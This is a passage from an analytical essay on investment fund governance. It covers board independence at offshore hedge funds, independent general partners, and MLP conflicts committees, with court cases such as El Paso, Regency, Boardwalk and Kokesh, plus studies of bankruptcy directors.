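Nothing expressly stops the directors from replacing the manager, but Clifford and colleagues note that they typically don't try. A manager who holds the appointing shares can replace the board first. Replacing the manager might also go against the wishes of the investors, who put money into the fund because they wanted that manager. The Hedge Fund Standards Board's *Response to Cayman Islands Monetary Authority Private Sector Consultation on Corporate Governance* (2013) makes this point, although the group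 prefers boards with an independent majority. Investors don't necessarily want the manager off the board, either. In some surveys, up to 70% of the people who choose hedge funds for institutions expected a senior member of the manager's firm to be on it.

Suspending redemptions is more realistic. If Weavering's directors had read the November report and stopped payments, they would have prevented the $111 million loss that the trial court counted, without needing to find a new manager or understand the trading strategy. They did postpone some payments that winter, but the judge found no sign that they had met to consider it. Stefan apparently just signed a backdated letter at his brother's request.

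Suspending withdrawals can also hurt investors. Many funds did so for the first time in late 2008, when they couldn't sell their assets, and some managers kept charging fees on the money that investors couldn't withdraw. A board that favours the manager can therefore use suspension to keep investors from leaving.

Directors can also resign. Professional directors depend on their reputations for work, so investors may take a resignation as a sign that something is wrong. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the threat of resignation is the main "stick" such directors have. Even a manager who holds all the votes has a reason to listen to them if he or she expects a resignation to set off withdrawals.

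### Evidence on hedge fund boards

Clifford and colleagues tested this with filings that funds make to the SEC when they raise money from American investors. Their sample covers 5,126 offshore funds and about 5,400 directors from 2009 to 2013. If boards existed only to satisfy the law, most would consist of a couple of insiders. In fact the median board had two outsiders and one insider, and 79% had at least one outsider. (An outsider here is someone with no disclosed job or other tie to the manager.)

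Funds with reputable independent directors were 83% less likely to commit fraud. They were also less likely to abuse their powers to restrict withdrawals. When a fund lost such a director, investors withdrew 4.7% of its capital in the same quarter, but there was no outflow if the fund found a replacement.

The earlier draft, which stops at 2012, has more on departures. It compares funds' quarterly flows after adjusting for recent performance, size, age and fees. Losing an outside director without replacing them was associated with an outflow of about 8%, and losing every outside director with an outflow of 27%. When another outsider took the seat, the outflow was only about 0.5%. Normally 2% of funds failed each quarter, but funds that had lost an outside director without replacing them were over nine times as likely to fail.

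These numbers are evidence that investors pay attention to resignations and are right to. They also show that a manager can weaken the signal by finding a replacement. The filings don't give the reason for a departure, so investors have to guess whether a director resigned in protest or just retired. They would presumably learn more from a "noisy" resignation.

It's much harder to say that the directors prevented anything. The manager chooses the board, and the draft states that its correlations can't establish cause. A manager planning a fraud has good reason to hire a brother and a stepfather instead of the well-known directors an honest manager would hire to reassure investors. The 83% gap could come largely from that choice. It would still help an investor pick a fund, but a regulator couldn't use it to predict what would happen if dishonest managers also had to appoint reputable directors.

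The study also offers little evidence on who should appoint directors, because managers typically appointed the outsiders too. It finds that outsiders are associated with better behaviour than insiders, even when the manager picks them. That counts against the view that a board is worthless if the manager appoints it, but it doesn't show whether directors chosen by investors would do better still.

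Szilagyi and Wong come closer to answering that question. They used documents that a fund of funds had gathered between 2008 and 2011 to compare the governance of 307 funds with their returns and risk. On average only 23% of directors were independent, partly because their stricter definition also excluded people with ties to the fund's administrator, lawyers or other service providers. Funds with more independent boards had higher returns for the risk they took. Funds with more directors experienced in risk management had lower risk without lower returns, but the average board had only 0.2 such directors.

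Funds that gave investors voting shares, which let them help elect directors, also had better returns for their risk and somewhat smaller falls from their peaks. This is the most direct evidence here for letting investors choose the board, but it's weak. The paper is an unfinished draft, and only some of its performance measures gave statistically significant results. Managers who grant votes may be better managers to begin with. Also, 55% of funds in the data gave investors votes, which is odd because the paper elsewhere describes funds as mostly giving them none.

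### Directors with dozens of seats

A small group of professionals holds most of these board seats. Clifford and colleagues counted 2,080 outside directors in their draft. The median director had seven seats, but 117 had twenty or more. In the paper's later version, directors with more than twenty seats held the majority of all directorships. Some people sat on hundreds of boards. In a 2011 survey by Carne, a fund services firm, 90% of investors thought independent directors had too many seats.

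A director who works 2,000 hours a year and has 100 seats can give each fund 20 hours, which might cover four short meetings and a careful look at the accounts. With 400 seats, each fund gets five hours. Many of these directors work for firms that employ staff to read the papers and flag problems, and the firms often put two colleagues on one board. In 2010, for example, the three directors of the Longacre Credit Event Offshore Fund were its co-founder and two employees of DMS Management. Hedge funds are also more alike than industrial companies, so what a director learns at one is useful at the next.

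Clifford and colleagues go further and argue that busy directors are more independent. If each of the 100 seats pays $12,000, resigning from one costs the director 1% of their fees, while a scandal there could put the other $1,188,000 at risk. In the inequality, S is small for any single seat, and reputation adds a lot to V. The evidence partly supports this argument. After a fund failed, its directors were nearly four times less likely to join another board.

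The argument's weak point is that the other 99 seats also come from managers. A fund's collapse is public, so it damages a director's reputation with everyone. But a director whom managers consider difficult might lose work over disputes that investors never hear about, and neither study measures that. We also can't judge directors' competence from the number of seats they hold. Don Seymour of DMS, quoted in Euromoney's *Corporate governance*, thought it unreasonable to expect any director to understand and monitor every risk in a sophisticated hedge fund. This sounds right, although the Weavering directors could have done their job with a few phone calls.

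The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority consulted on new governance guidance in early 2013, between the two Weavering judgments. It proposed general principles for banks, insurers and funds alike, and a public database of directors. The Hedge Fund Standards Board, whose members include both managers and investors, replied that the draft's list of a board's responsibilities left out conflicts of interest between managers and investors. It also wanted the database to be searchable by director's name and to show past board seats, which would make the busiest directors easier to spot.

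The Directors Registration and Licensing Law followed in 2014. It required fund directors to register with the regulator, and those with twenty or more seats generally had to get a licence. In 2023 the regulator introduced a binding rule on corporate governance. These measures cover who is fit to be a director and how boards should work, but they let the manager keep the shares that carry the right to appoint directors. A manager can have an outsider hold those shares but doesn't have to.

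## General partners that the manager does not own

In a partnership, whoever owns the general partner (GP) has much the same power as the holder of Weavering's management shares. The manager can make the GP more independent by adding independent directors to its board or by handing its controlling share to an outsider. People often confuse the two, but a manager that only adds directors still owns the GP and can replace them.

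### Independent directors on the manager's GP

Investors in partnerships have commonly let a general partner controlled by the manager act without independent oversight, according to *Independent directors on hedge fund and private equity boards* (2020) by the offshore law firm Ogier. Ogier saw this gradually changing as hedge fund investors, who were used to independent directors, moved money into private equity. These investors wanted someone to check that managers followed their own policies on expenses, valuations and conflicts of interest. Some managers were also glad to leave compliance to a specialist.

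These outsiders don't always join the GP's board. Ogier most often saw them on a separate "independent management committee". Unlike advisory committee members, they don't represent particular investors. Cayman law exempts investors on committees from fiduciary duties, but in 2020 it was unclear whether the exemption also covered independent members. Ogier thought the answer would depend on the partnership agreement. The committee has a narrower job than a company's board, because the GP still runs the partnership.

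Some GPs have independent directors because a bank asked for them. Lenders sometimes require an independent director's approval for any bankruptcy filing, according to Maples Group's *GP Structuring in Cayman Islands Fund Formation* (2026). A director with only that power protects the lender's collateral and has no say over a sale between the fund and its manager.

### A trustee that owns the GP

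Maples Group's *Independent GP Solutions for Investment Funds* describes how a manager gives up ownership of the GP. A professional trustee typically holds the controlling share in a trust, which can be charitable. This is an appointing share, like the one Anthropic's trust holds. The table compares how the two reforms normally work, though a particular fund's documents may differ.

| | Manager owns the GP and adds independent directors | Trustee owns the GP |
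|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The manager | The trustee, which the manager usually chose |
| Who can remove them | The manager | The trustee, though the manager may have a say in who the trustee is |
| Who pays them | Usually the fund, on terms the manager arranged | Usually the fund, on terms the manager arranged |
| Whether the GP can dismiss the manager | In theory, but the manager can replace the directors first | Yes, if the management contract allows it |

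A trustee-owned GP would still find it hard to dismiss the manager, because it would need a replacement. Maples doesn't mention dismissal when it describes the benefits of an independent GP. Investors may even lose some protection because, given Steindli's point about service contracts, they might need the GP to sue the manager for them.

Investors who want to replace the GP itself face another obstacle in the Cayman Islands. The change has no effect until someone files a notice with the registrar, and Maples Group notes that the outgoing GP typically files it. Maples raises this as a problem for lenders, but a GP that didn't want to leave could presumably also stall investors by delaying the notice.

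When a charitable trust holds the share in the general partner (GP), that share belongs in substance to charity. Neither the manager nor the investors own the GP, and the charity gains nothing if the fund gets a better price for its assets. The trust therefore doesn't supply the positive incentive that Bebchuk and Kastiel call for.

### Why managers give up the share

Maples Group lists mainly regulatory, commercial and tax reasons for a manager not to own the GP. Accounting is another reason, because a manager that owns the GP may have to consolidate the fund, which means including the fund's assets and debts in its own accounts. The manager may be able to avoid this if a trustee holds the GP's shares instead.

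Investor protection is also a motive, but a less prominent one. Maples writes that a board of independent directors helps to minimise conflicts of interest with the manager, and that investors often prefer or require one. I expect the motive to affect how the board behaves, since a manager can get the tax or accounting benefit even if the GP's directors never refuse anything.

No reliable count of independently owned GPs seems to exist. Maples calls them "increasingly used", especially in private credit, where funds lend to companies. But Maples sells the trustees, directors and legal advice that such a GP needs, so it has a reason to make them sound popular. The nearest figure, also from Maples, is that 42% of Cayman partnership funds launched in 2025 had some form of independent oversight. This often meant committees or directors at a GP that the manager may well have owned, so the share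 of funds with an independent GP could be much smaller.

### Independent general partners in public funds

An older American arrangement made independent people general partners in a fund. A business development company (BDC) is a fund that invests in small, growing companies and is open to the public. Under the U.S. Code, most of a BDC's directors, or most of its general partners if it is a partnership, must have no disqualifying ties to it. In the 1980s, sponsors set up several BDCs as partnerships in which a few individuals served as independent general partners alongside a managing general partner that the sponsor owned.

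The independent general partners had far more power than a modern advisory committee. Technology Funding Venture Partners IV's *Amended and Restated Limited Partnership Agreement* set up a management committee on which three independent general partners outnumbered the representatives of two managing general partners. Investors elected the general partners each year. The partnership paid each independent general partner $10,000 a year plus meeting fees, up to a total of $20,000. The independent general partners had to approve the choice of auditor and could end a contract with the manager's affiliates on 60 days' notice.

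Any two of the three could also remove the managing GPs without cause. Investors in a modern private fund typically need 75% of the votes to do that. The managers could not easily retaliate, because the committee needed cause and the votes of two-thirds of its other members, including a majority of the remaining independents, to remove an independent. Otherwise, only the investors could remove one.

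ML Venture Partners II's *Form 10-K* (1994) describes a similar structure at a $120 million venture fund that Merrill Lynch sponsored. Four individual general partners, three of them independent, supervised the managing GP. The general partners approved payouts to investors and oversaw how the fund valued its holdings. The fund's *Form 10-Q* (1998) reports that the four individuals voted in July 1997 to extend the fund by two years.

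That vote also extended the independents' own pay. The independents cost the fund $63,000 in the first nine months of 1998, when it had $17 million left and paid the manager $150,000. They may still have been right to extend, because the fund had stakes in private companies that were hard to sell quickly. By September 1998 investors had received $1,525 for each $1,000 unit, so the fund had made them money.

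### The ML-Lee funds

Merrill Lynch also sponsored the ML-Lee funds with Thomas H. Lee's Boston buyout firm. The funds raised about $700 million in 1987 and 1989 for mezzanine investments, which are mostly loans that rank behind a company's other debts and come with a chance to share in its growth. Each of the later two funds had four individual general partners and one managing general partner, according to the SEC's *ML-Lee Acquisition Fund II, L.P* (2003).

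PE Hub's *After Settling Suits Tom Lee Readies New Mezzanine Fund* reports that investors sued, alleging that the sponsors had used a fund to buy securities of companies in which Lee's firm already had a stake, such as Hills Department Stores, mainly to protect that stake. A sponsor could gain from this because new money gives a struggling company time to recover. If the company recovers, the sponsor's old shares rise in value, but if it fails, the fund loses its new money too. An independent general partner should watch for this kind of deal.

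General partners were among the defendants. In one of the cases, *Seidel v. Lee*, Chief Judge Farnan (1996) lists three men, Vernon Alden, Joseph Bower and Stanley Feldberg, who shared lawyers with the fund and not with Lee or Merrill Lynch. They were probably the fund's independent general partners. If so, investors could at least sue them, which is harder with an advisory committee whose members owe no duties.

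The defendants settled four lawsuits for about $20 million, according to a source close to one of the plaintiffs. Lee called them "strike suits", meaning suits brought to extract a settlement, and blamed the collapse of the junk bond market. He said the funds had recovered to earn 17% and 25% a year before fees. The settlement doesn't establish that anyone breached a duty, and the funds could have earned those returns despite a bad deal. Lee's firm changed its plans for the next mezzanine fund so that it would invest only alongside the firm's own buyouts and at the same time. A source close to the firm said this was meant to avoid many of the alleged conflicts.

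The individual general partners had a conflict of interest of their own when they were in charge of winding up the later funds. By the end of 2002, the funds had only about $30 million in cash and short-term investments left for some 26,000 investors. The partners decided to hold this money back in case of claims, and they stood to benefit from some of the possible claims, which were for indemnities that the funds owed to their general partners. Nobody had made a claim by February 2003. A reserve was a normal precaution, but the partners' independence from the manager did not resolve this conflict.

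### What happened at Technology Funding

Of these funds, the Technology Funding partnership had the strongest formal protections, but its investors fared worst. It was one of four BDCs that Charles Kokesh controlled, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Proceedings*. The four had raised about $128 million from at least 21,000 people. In its *Complaint* (2009), the SEC alleged that Kokesh took about $45 million from the four funds between 1995 and 2007.

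Much of this money was in payments that looked ordinary. The agreements required the managers to cover their own rent and the salaries of the people who controlled them, but Kokesh's firms charged the partnerships at least $15 million for these expenses between 1995 and 2000. In 2000 the firms also took about $6 million from three of the partnerships as "tax distributions", although no tax was due.

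That year Kokesh asked investors to change the agreements so that the partnerships could pay the rent and salaries. The proxy statement gave his pay for 2000 as $297,219, but it was $1,022,293, because the lower figure left out one of his two firms. Investors could vote, but they relied on the manager for the facts. They had invested about $6,000 each on average, so few had much reason to check.

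A jury found against Kokesh in November 2014. The court ordered him to give up $34.9 million plus $18.1 million in interest, and to pay a $2.4 million penalty, according to the Tenth Circuit's *SEC v. Kokesh* (2016). The Supreme Court then applied a five-year time limit to orders to give up money, so the courts couldn't make up for oversight that had failed years earlier. In March 2018 the Tenth Circuit cut the $34.9 million to about $5 million, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2018).

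The SEC's account of the facts doesn't mention the independent general partners. Kokesh may have deceived them, they may not have looked, or they may have known. In the inequality V > p × S, p should have been low because the managers couldn't easily remove the independents, and S should have been low because the seat paid at most $20,000 a year (unless they also got consulting fees, which the agreement allowed). An independent who knew about the payments had little to lose by objecting, so I suspect they didn't know, although friendship with Kokesh could also explain their silence. The agreement entitled them to information about the managers' other venture investments "upon request", so they would have had to think to ask for it.

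Technology Funding isn't typical, though. Walsh (2016), in *SEC Oversight of Business Development Companies*, found that the SEC had brought relatively few enforcement cases against BDCs. That could mean their independent directors and general partners mostly do their job, or that the other rules for public funds prevent misconduct.

### Who else the trustee works for

The independent general partners at least faced an annual vote by investors. A modern share trustee may depend on the manager for most of its business. Maples, for example, offers trustees, directors, fund administration and legal services, and a manager can buy all of them for every fund it sets up.

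Suppose a trustee earns $10,000 a year for holding one GP's share, and the trustee's group earns another $1.5 million a year from the same manager's other funds. If replacing the GP's directors for not standing up to the manager raised the chance of losing the manager's business by 20 percentage points, the group's expected loss would be about $300,000 a year. For a trustee with no other work from that manager, the expected loss would be only $2,000 a year. Both trustees are formally independent, and a lawyer who checked only who owns the GP couldn't tell them apart.

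The same is true of a professional director. Clifford and colleagues argued that a director with 100 seats can risk losing one, but this holds only if the seats come from many different managers. If one manager supplies forty of them, the director could lose all forty in a quarrel over one fund.

Concern for its reputation may not push a trustee group to act either, because its clients are mostly managers, as a busy director's are. Investors could ask how much the trustee's group earns from the manager, or insist on a trustee that does no other work for the manager. They could also choose the trustee themselves, but the manager has usually set up the GP before most investors have signed.

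## Publicly traded partnerships: conflicts committees picked by the sponsor

Some partnerships list their units on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them. Lawyers call a large one a master limited partnership, or MLP (Martin 2015, *An MLP Overpaid*). Many MLPs own gas or oil pipelines. The sponsor is typically an energy company, which sets up the partnership, keeps the GP, appoints its directors and sells units to the public. Over the following years, the sponsor sells the partnership more of its pipelines in deals called dropdowns.

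The sponsor is on both sides of a dropdown, as the manager is with the warehouse. The GP's board therefore often forms a conflicts committee of a few directors who don't work for the sponsor to review the deal. Members of a private fund's advisory committee at least work for investors, but these directors owe their seats to the sponsor. Outsiders rarely learn how such a committee bargains. The Ascent dispute went to a private arbitrator, but MLP investors have sued in open court, and three Delaware cases have put a good deal of evidence on the public record.

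### How committee approval protects a deal

El Paso Corporation, a Houston gas company, controlled El Paso Pipeline Partners. The partnership had no employees, and four of the seven directors on its general partner's board were senior managers of the parent, according to the trial judge (Laster, 2015, *In re El Paso Pipeline Partners, L.P. Derivative Litigation*). Both sides had a reason to do dropdowns, in which the parent sold assets to the partnership. The partnership paid no corporate tax, so investors valued pipeline income more highly when the partnership earned it, and selling to the partnership was the parent's cheapest way of raising money.

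The parent and the partnership's other investors had opposite interests in the price. The parent owned slightly over half of the partnership, so if the partnership overpaid by $10 million, the parent gained nearly $5 million at the other investors' expense. The parent also had special rights to a larger share of the partnership's cash as payouts rose.

The partnership agreement gave the GP four ways to clear a deal with its own parent:

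- a conflicts committee could approve it, which the agreement called "Special Approval"
- the unitholders with no ties to the GP could approve it
- the terms could be as good as unrelated parties would generally offer
- the terms could be fair and reasonable to the partnership.

The board chose committee approval every time. A court then asked only whether the members had believed in good faith that the deal was in the partnership's best interests. They could pass that test even if their belief was unreasonable and the price unfair. The court presumed good faith, so an investor had to prove that the members hadn't held that belief. MLP agreements often waive fiduciary duties, as private funds' agreements do, which leaves investors with little else to sue over. A committee that bargains badly but sincerely therefore protects a deal from lawsuits as well as one that bargains hard.

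### The price of Elba

Between 2008 and 2010 the partnership bought assets from its parent five times, for about $4.2 billion in all. The same three directors sat on the conflicts committee each time. Ronald Kuehn had chaired the parent's board until 2009 and had once been its interim chief executive. William Smith had spent most of his career at a company the parent later bought, and had reported to Kuehn for years. Arthur Reichstetter, a retired investment banker, had few ties to the parent and did all the bargaining. All three met the New York Stock Exchange's independence standards for audit committees.

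Two of the deals involved Elba, a terminal in Georgia for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG), and its connecting pipeline. In spring 2010 the parent offered the partnership 51% of the terminal and pipeline. Buyers price such assets as a multiple of yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The parent's managers told their own board that recent deals had been at 8 to 10 times earnings, and they asked the partnership for 11. John Sult, the finance chief, testified that he always built a cushion into the price for the committee to negotiate away. On the day he made the formal proposal, a colleague sent him an analysis of a stake in another LNG terminal, which the parent had a right to buy at about 9 times earnings. Sult's verdict was "Not a pretty picture", and the parent did not buy the stake.

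The parent offered the remaining 49% that autumn. The table shows the bargaining over both stakes. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include debt the partnership took on.

| | Spring: 51% of Elba | Autumn: 49% of Elba |
|---|---|---|
| Value implied by the members' emails in the spring | 725–780 | 711–764 |
| Parent's asking price | 1,053 | 948 |
| Committee's counteroffer | 860–870 | 900 |
| Price paid | 963 | at least 931 |

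In the spring, Reichstetter's first counteroffer was $80 million above the highest figure the committee members had discussed among themselves. Sult still thought it was too low, and phoned the committee's financial adviser to dispute the multiple used to calculate it. Reichstetter then emailed Sult to reassure him, and they soon agreed on $963 million. The partnership's units fell 3.6% on the news, against 0.7% for similar companies. Kuehn wrote to the other members that "the next time we will have to negotiate harder."

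In September, Kuehn told Reichstetter that buying much more LNG business wasn't in the partnership's interests. Reichstetter replied, "It is as though you are reading my mind." A month later, the parent offered them the rest of Elba. Kuehn emailed his objections, but added that a share of Southern, an ordinary gas pipeline, would make the deal easier to accept. Reichstetter asked for $48 million off the price of Elba, and Sult quickly agreed.

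Sult then proposed that the partnership also buy 15% of Southern, at a single price of $1,412 million for everything. Four days later the committee approved the package without learning how much of the price was for each asset, although Reichstetter had earlier told the adviser to value each one individually. Elba's share was at least $931 million in the adviser's internal figures, so at least $31 million of the $48 million discount had disappeared.

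### The committee's adviser

The adviser was Tudor, Pickering, Holt & Co., a Houston investment bank. It earned $500,000 on each deal, but only if it gave an opinion that the price was fair. Sult told the bank about the spring deal and hired it before he made the proposal. The committee members didn't know that he spoke to their advisers privately.

Tudor changed its methods from one deal to the next, and every change made the parent's price look better. In the spring it sorted past deals into purchases of control and purchases of minority stakes, then left the cheaper minority group out of its summary. In the summer, when the partnership was buying only 16% of Southern, Tudor moved an expensive purchase of exactly 50% into the minority group, which brought the new price within that group's range. In the autumn it merged the groups. Tudor didn't point out the changes, and the members didn't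 notice them.

The members also misunderstood what they were buying. Elba's income came from long contracts with shell companies owned by British Gas and Shell. The members believed that solvent affiliates had guaranteed more than 90% of that income, but the real figure was 17%. A Tudor slide from the spring had a column showing the guaranteed share of the remaining revenue, but Tudor dropped the column when it reused the slide in the autumn.

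The members mainly asked whether a deal was "accretive", meaning it would let the partnership pay out more per unit. This is a poor test of price. Suppose an asset brings in $6 million a year and is worth $60 million. A partnership that borrows $90 million at 6% to buy it pays $5.4 million a year in interest and has $600,000 left to distribute. Payouts rise, although the partnership has overpaid by $30 million. Reichstetter testified that he couldn't recall any opening offer from the parent that would have failed this test.

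### Why the committee gave in

Laster found that the members "went through the motions" and never formed the belief that the agreement required. He accepted an expert's valuation of $760 million for the autumn stake, which put the overpayment at $171 million. The members' own spring estimates were close to the expert's figure, though partly by luck, since the members were wrong about the guarantees. They at least had good reason to think the price was too high.

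The inequality V > p × S, in which directors object only if they value objecting more than they fear losing their seats, explains some of this. Kuehn owned about twice as much equity in the parent as in the partnership, which gave him a further reason to go along. But the opinion describes no threat to anyone's seat, and Reichstetter doesn't fit the inequality well. He owned no shares in the parent, and his units in the partnership were a substantial part of his wealth, so he had an incentive to protect the other investors, but he still conceded. According to Laster, the spring price was high because Reichstetter faced a determined controller and wanted to please its managers.

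An independent appointer would probably not have chosen Kuehn or Smith, but might well have chosen someone like Reichstetter. The case is therefore only moderate evidence about the effect of who appoints the committee. It is stronger evidence against letting the seller brief the committee's adviser in private, and against paying that adviser only if the deal goes through.

### Who could collect the damages

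Laster ordered the GP to pay the $171 million and held nobody else liable. He stressed that no single flaw would have been enough. Before trial, he had rejected the challenge to the spring deal, even though the committee had paid nearly a quarter more than its own top estimate, because bargaining badly does not amount to bad faith.

The investors then lost the award because Kinder Morgan, another pipeline company, had acquired the partnership. It bought the parent while the litigation was pending, according to Justia's *In re El Paso Pipeline Partners, L.P. Derivative Litig* (2015), and took over the rest of the partnership in 2014. When a partnership overpays, the partnership is normally the one harmed, so it would collect any damages. But Kinder Morgan now owned both the partnership and the GP that owed it the money, so it would have been paying itself.

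Laster let the case continue for the former investors in December 2015. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court reversed him, holding that the claim belonged to the partnership alone and that the investor who brought it had lost the right to pursue it when the merger closed. The court didn't need to decide whether the committee had acted in good faith. The case left a detailed record of how the committee had failed, but the investors recovered nothing from the judgment.

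### Regency: a committee member with two seats

In 2015 Energy Transfer Partners took over Regency Energy Partners. Energy Transfer Equity controlled both partnerships' GPs. Regency's GP obtained approval from a conflicts committee and from a majority of the unitholders with no ties to the GP. Under Regency's partnership agreement, either approval could protect the merger from challenge.

One committee member, Brannon, also sat on the board of Sunoco, a related partnership, although the agreement barred committee members from serving on affiliates' boards. He left Sunoco's board four days after his appointment to the committee and rejoined it on the day the merger closed, according to Quimbee's *Dieckman v. Regency General Partner LP*. The statement unitholders received before voting didn't mention this.

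The trial court at first dismissed a unitholder's lawsuit because the unitholders had approved the merger. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in January 2017. The partnership agreement disclaimed fiduciary duties, but the court relied on the implied covenant of good faith, which parties can't remove. According to LexPlug's *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP, Regency GP LLC*, the court ruled that a GP that offers investors the protection of a vote and a conflicts committee may not obtain their approval by misleading voters or putting conflicted people on the committee. In October 2019 the trial court held that neither the committee's approval nor the unitholders' vote counted, because the GP hadn't properly constituted the committee and had told voters too little (Potter Anderson's *Dieckman v. Regency GP LP* describes both defects).

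Without those approvals, the GP had to defend the merger itself, and it won. In 2021, after a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the merger was fair and reasonable to Regency and its unitholders, and that the GP hadn't acted in bad faith. The unitholder failed to prove any loss. His expert compared a value based on forecast payouts with a market price, but every like-for-like comparison showed no damages. The market reacted well to the merger, and the committee members believed in it, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Merger Was Fair And Reasonable*.

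El Paso's committee approved a bad deal despite passing the formal tests of independence, and the deal Regency's committee approved was fair even though the committee failed those tests. Two cases can't establish how well the tests work in general, but the Regency rulings suggest a use for strict rules on who may sit on a committee. When a sponsor breaks those rules, the court considers whether the deal was fair rather than what the members believed, and investors have a better chance of winning on fairness.

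### Boardwalk: which body decides

Loews Corporation set up Boardwalk Pipeline Partners in 2005, when federal tax policy favoured pipelines organised as partnerships. Loews kept a right to buy out the public investors if that policy became unfavourable. *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025), the latest full account of the dispute, describes the chain of control. Boardwalk's general partner was another partnership, whose own general partner was a company. That company's board had four independent directors and four Loews insiders, but its only member was a holding company that Loews owned.

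To use the buyout right, the GP needed a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to seriously reduce the maximum rates its pipelines could charge. The opinion also had to be "acceptable to the general partner", but the agreement didn't specify whether the GP's board or the holding company would decide if it was. Loews could decide alone if the choice belonged to the holding company. The board had four Loews insiders and four independent directors, so the insiders would presumably have needed at least one independent director's vote.

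In March 2018 the energy regulator, FERC, proposed to end a tax allowance for such partnerships. Boardwalk's rates specialist thought its pipelines were fairly well protected. Loews asked for the opinion from the Baker Botts lawyer who had written the buyout clause in 2005. While he was working on it, Loews edited a draft press release to describe a small effect on revenues instead of on rates, because the buyout right depended on rates. A Baker Botts partner who specialised in FERC matters said the proposals weren't final and probably wouldn't affect Boardwalk's rates, but the firm gave the opinion anyway.

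Loews hired a second law firm, Skadden, which advised that the holding company could reasonably accept the first firm's opinion but gave no view of its own on whether the rates would fall. The holding company accepted the opinion, and the GP bought the public's units for about $1.5 billion. Hours after the deal closed, FERC issued final decisions that did not affect Boardwalk's maximum rates.

In 2021 the trial court awarded the investors about $690 million. It found that Baker Botts hadn't given its opinion in good faith. It also held that the board should have decided whether to accept the opinion, because the agreement was ambiguous and courts read such ambiguities in investors' favour. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2022, ruling that the holding company was the right decision-maker and had reasonably relied on Skadden. Under the agreement, that reliance created a conclusive presumption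 of good faith, so the GP owed no damages.

The trial court took this to mean that nobody had breached the agreement, and in 2024 it dismissed the remaining claims. In December 2025 the Supreme Court said, by three votes to two, that it had not meant that. The majority held that the GP did breach the agreement, because a lawyer's bad-faith opinion can't trigger the buyout, even if a second firm calls it acceptable. The two dissenters thought that the opinion was good enough and that the trial judge had substituted his own reading of the clause for the lawyers'.

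The GP still owes no damages, but the majority sent back a claim that Loews had wrongfully interfered with the investors' contract. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court also sent back a second claim, that the buyout had unjustly enriched Loews, in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026). Loews confirmed in its 2025 results that both claims remained. More than seven years after the buyout, the courts had found a breach but hadn't settled whether anyone must pay.

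Loews didn't need the consent of the four independent directors, so nobody knows how they would have voted. Appointing them differently would not have changed this decision. They would have had a say if the agreement had named the board as the decision-maker or required a majority of them to agree. The requirement for an honest legal opinion gave investors their strongest argument, but enforcing it took years of litigation.

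### The deals nobody sued over

These three cases don't show how often a sponsor's committee gives in, because investors sue over the deals that look worst and judges dismiss many of the suits before anyone testifies. El Paso's partnership completed nine dropdowns by 2012. Investors challenged at least three of them, and only one challenge reached trial. According to Today's General Counsel's *Lessons From Delaware’s Recent El Paso Decision* (2015), that case was the first in which a court held anyone liable over a dropdown, although investors had brought several earlier suits.

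Investors may have lost those earlier cases because most committees do their job, or because investors can rarely prove what a committee member believed. The El Paso spring deal supports the second explanation, because the defendants won even though the committee had paid well above its own estimates. Laster had expected the members to give a credible account of the autumn deal at trial.

The El Paso record includes some evidence about deals that never reached trial. In each of the five dropdowns through 2010, the same committee obtained a small improvement on the parent's opening offer and then approved the deal, and the same bank certified that the price was fair. But this was one committee at one company. Finding out how common its behaviour is would require comparing many boards, including those whose decisions nobody challenged.

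## Studies of directors chosen by those they oversee

Researchers have compared many boards at bankrupt companies, listed companies and American mutual funds. They couldn't assign directors at random, so companies with dependent boards may differ from the rest in other ways. The bankruptcies are most like the El Paso case, because in both a controlling owner picks the directors who judge its deals.

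### Directors appointed on the eve of bankruptcy

A private equity manager often buys a company with borrowed money. If the company later fails, its creditors may accuse the manager of taking cash or assets that the company needed to pay its debts. Such a claim usually belongs to the company, so the decision to sue rests with the company's board, which the manager chose.

In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, the American procedure for reorganising a company's debts, that board normally stays in charge under a judge's supervision. An official committee represents the unsecured creditors, who have no collateral and usually stand to lose the most. Selbst (2026) explains in *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors and the Evolution of Corporate Governance* that the committee can investigate the owner, and that a court can let it sue on the company's behalf if the board unjustifiably refuses to sue.

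Many boards now add one or two bankruptcy experts shortly before the filing and put them in charge of these claims. The shoe retailer Nine West did so in August 2017. Its creditors alleged that its owner, Sycamore Partners, had taken more than $1 billion. The new directors had no earlier ties to Sycamore or Nine West, and the judge let them control the claims. The directors blocked the creditors' attempts to sue and settled for about $100 million.

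In *The Rise of Bankruptcy Directors*, Ellias, Kamar and Kastiel (2023) call these directors bankruptcy directors. They collected court filings from large companies that entered Chapter 11 between 2004 and 2019. The share of companies claiming to have an independent director rose from 3.7% to 48.3% over that period. Of the 454 companies with usable filings, 78 had one. Over 60% of those 78 had a controlling shareholder, and in about half the cases the directors investigated claims against insiders.

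Unsecured creditors recovered "on average 20% less" when a company had a bankruptcy director. The regression measures recovery as a share of what the company owed, so "20%" means 20 percentage points. If the company owed unsecured creditors $500 million, they would get $100 million less.

The simple averages are much closer together. Creditors recovered 28% of their money with bankruptcy directors and 37% without them, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. Ellias and his co-authors attribute the difference between the two results to their controls for factors such as debt and industry. But the regression covers only the 194 cases with enough financial data, and among these the gap is already 19 points before any controls. The headline result therefore depends a good deal on which companies had enough data to be included. The recovery figures are also forecasts from the companies'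 own bankruptcy plans, so creditors may have received more or less.

The larger problem is that a company may appoint a bankruptcy director because its case is unusually bad. It may be more deeply insolvent than its accounts suggest, or its owner may have taken more money out of it. Ellias and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, and claim only that the burden of proof now falls on people who think these directors improve matters. That modest claim seems to me a fair reading of a correlation, but people often repeat the figure without the caveat.

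### How a cheap settlement could happen

Payless, another shoe retailer, paid $350 million in dividends to its private equity owners before it filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Its bankruptcy director, Charles Cremens, interviewed twelve witnesses and reviewed hundreds of documents. He didn't hire an expert to determine whether Payless was solvent when it paid the dividends, although the claims largely depended on that. He also opposed the creditors' attempt to hire their own financial adviser, arguing that he was already investigating.

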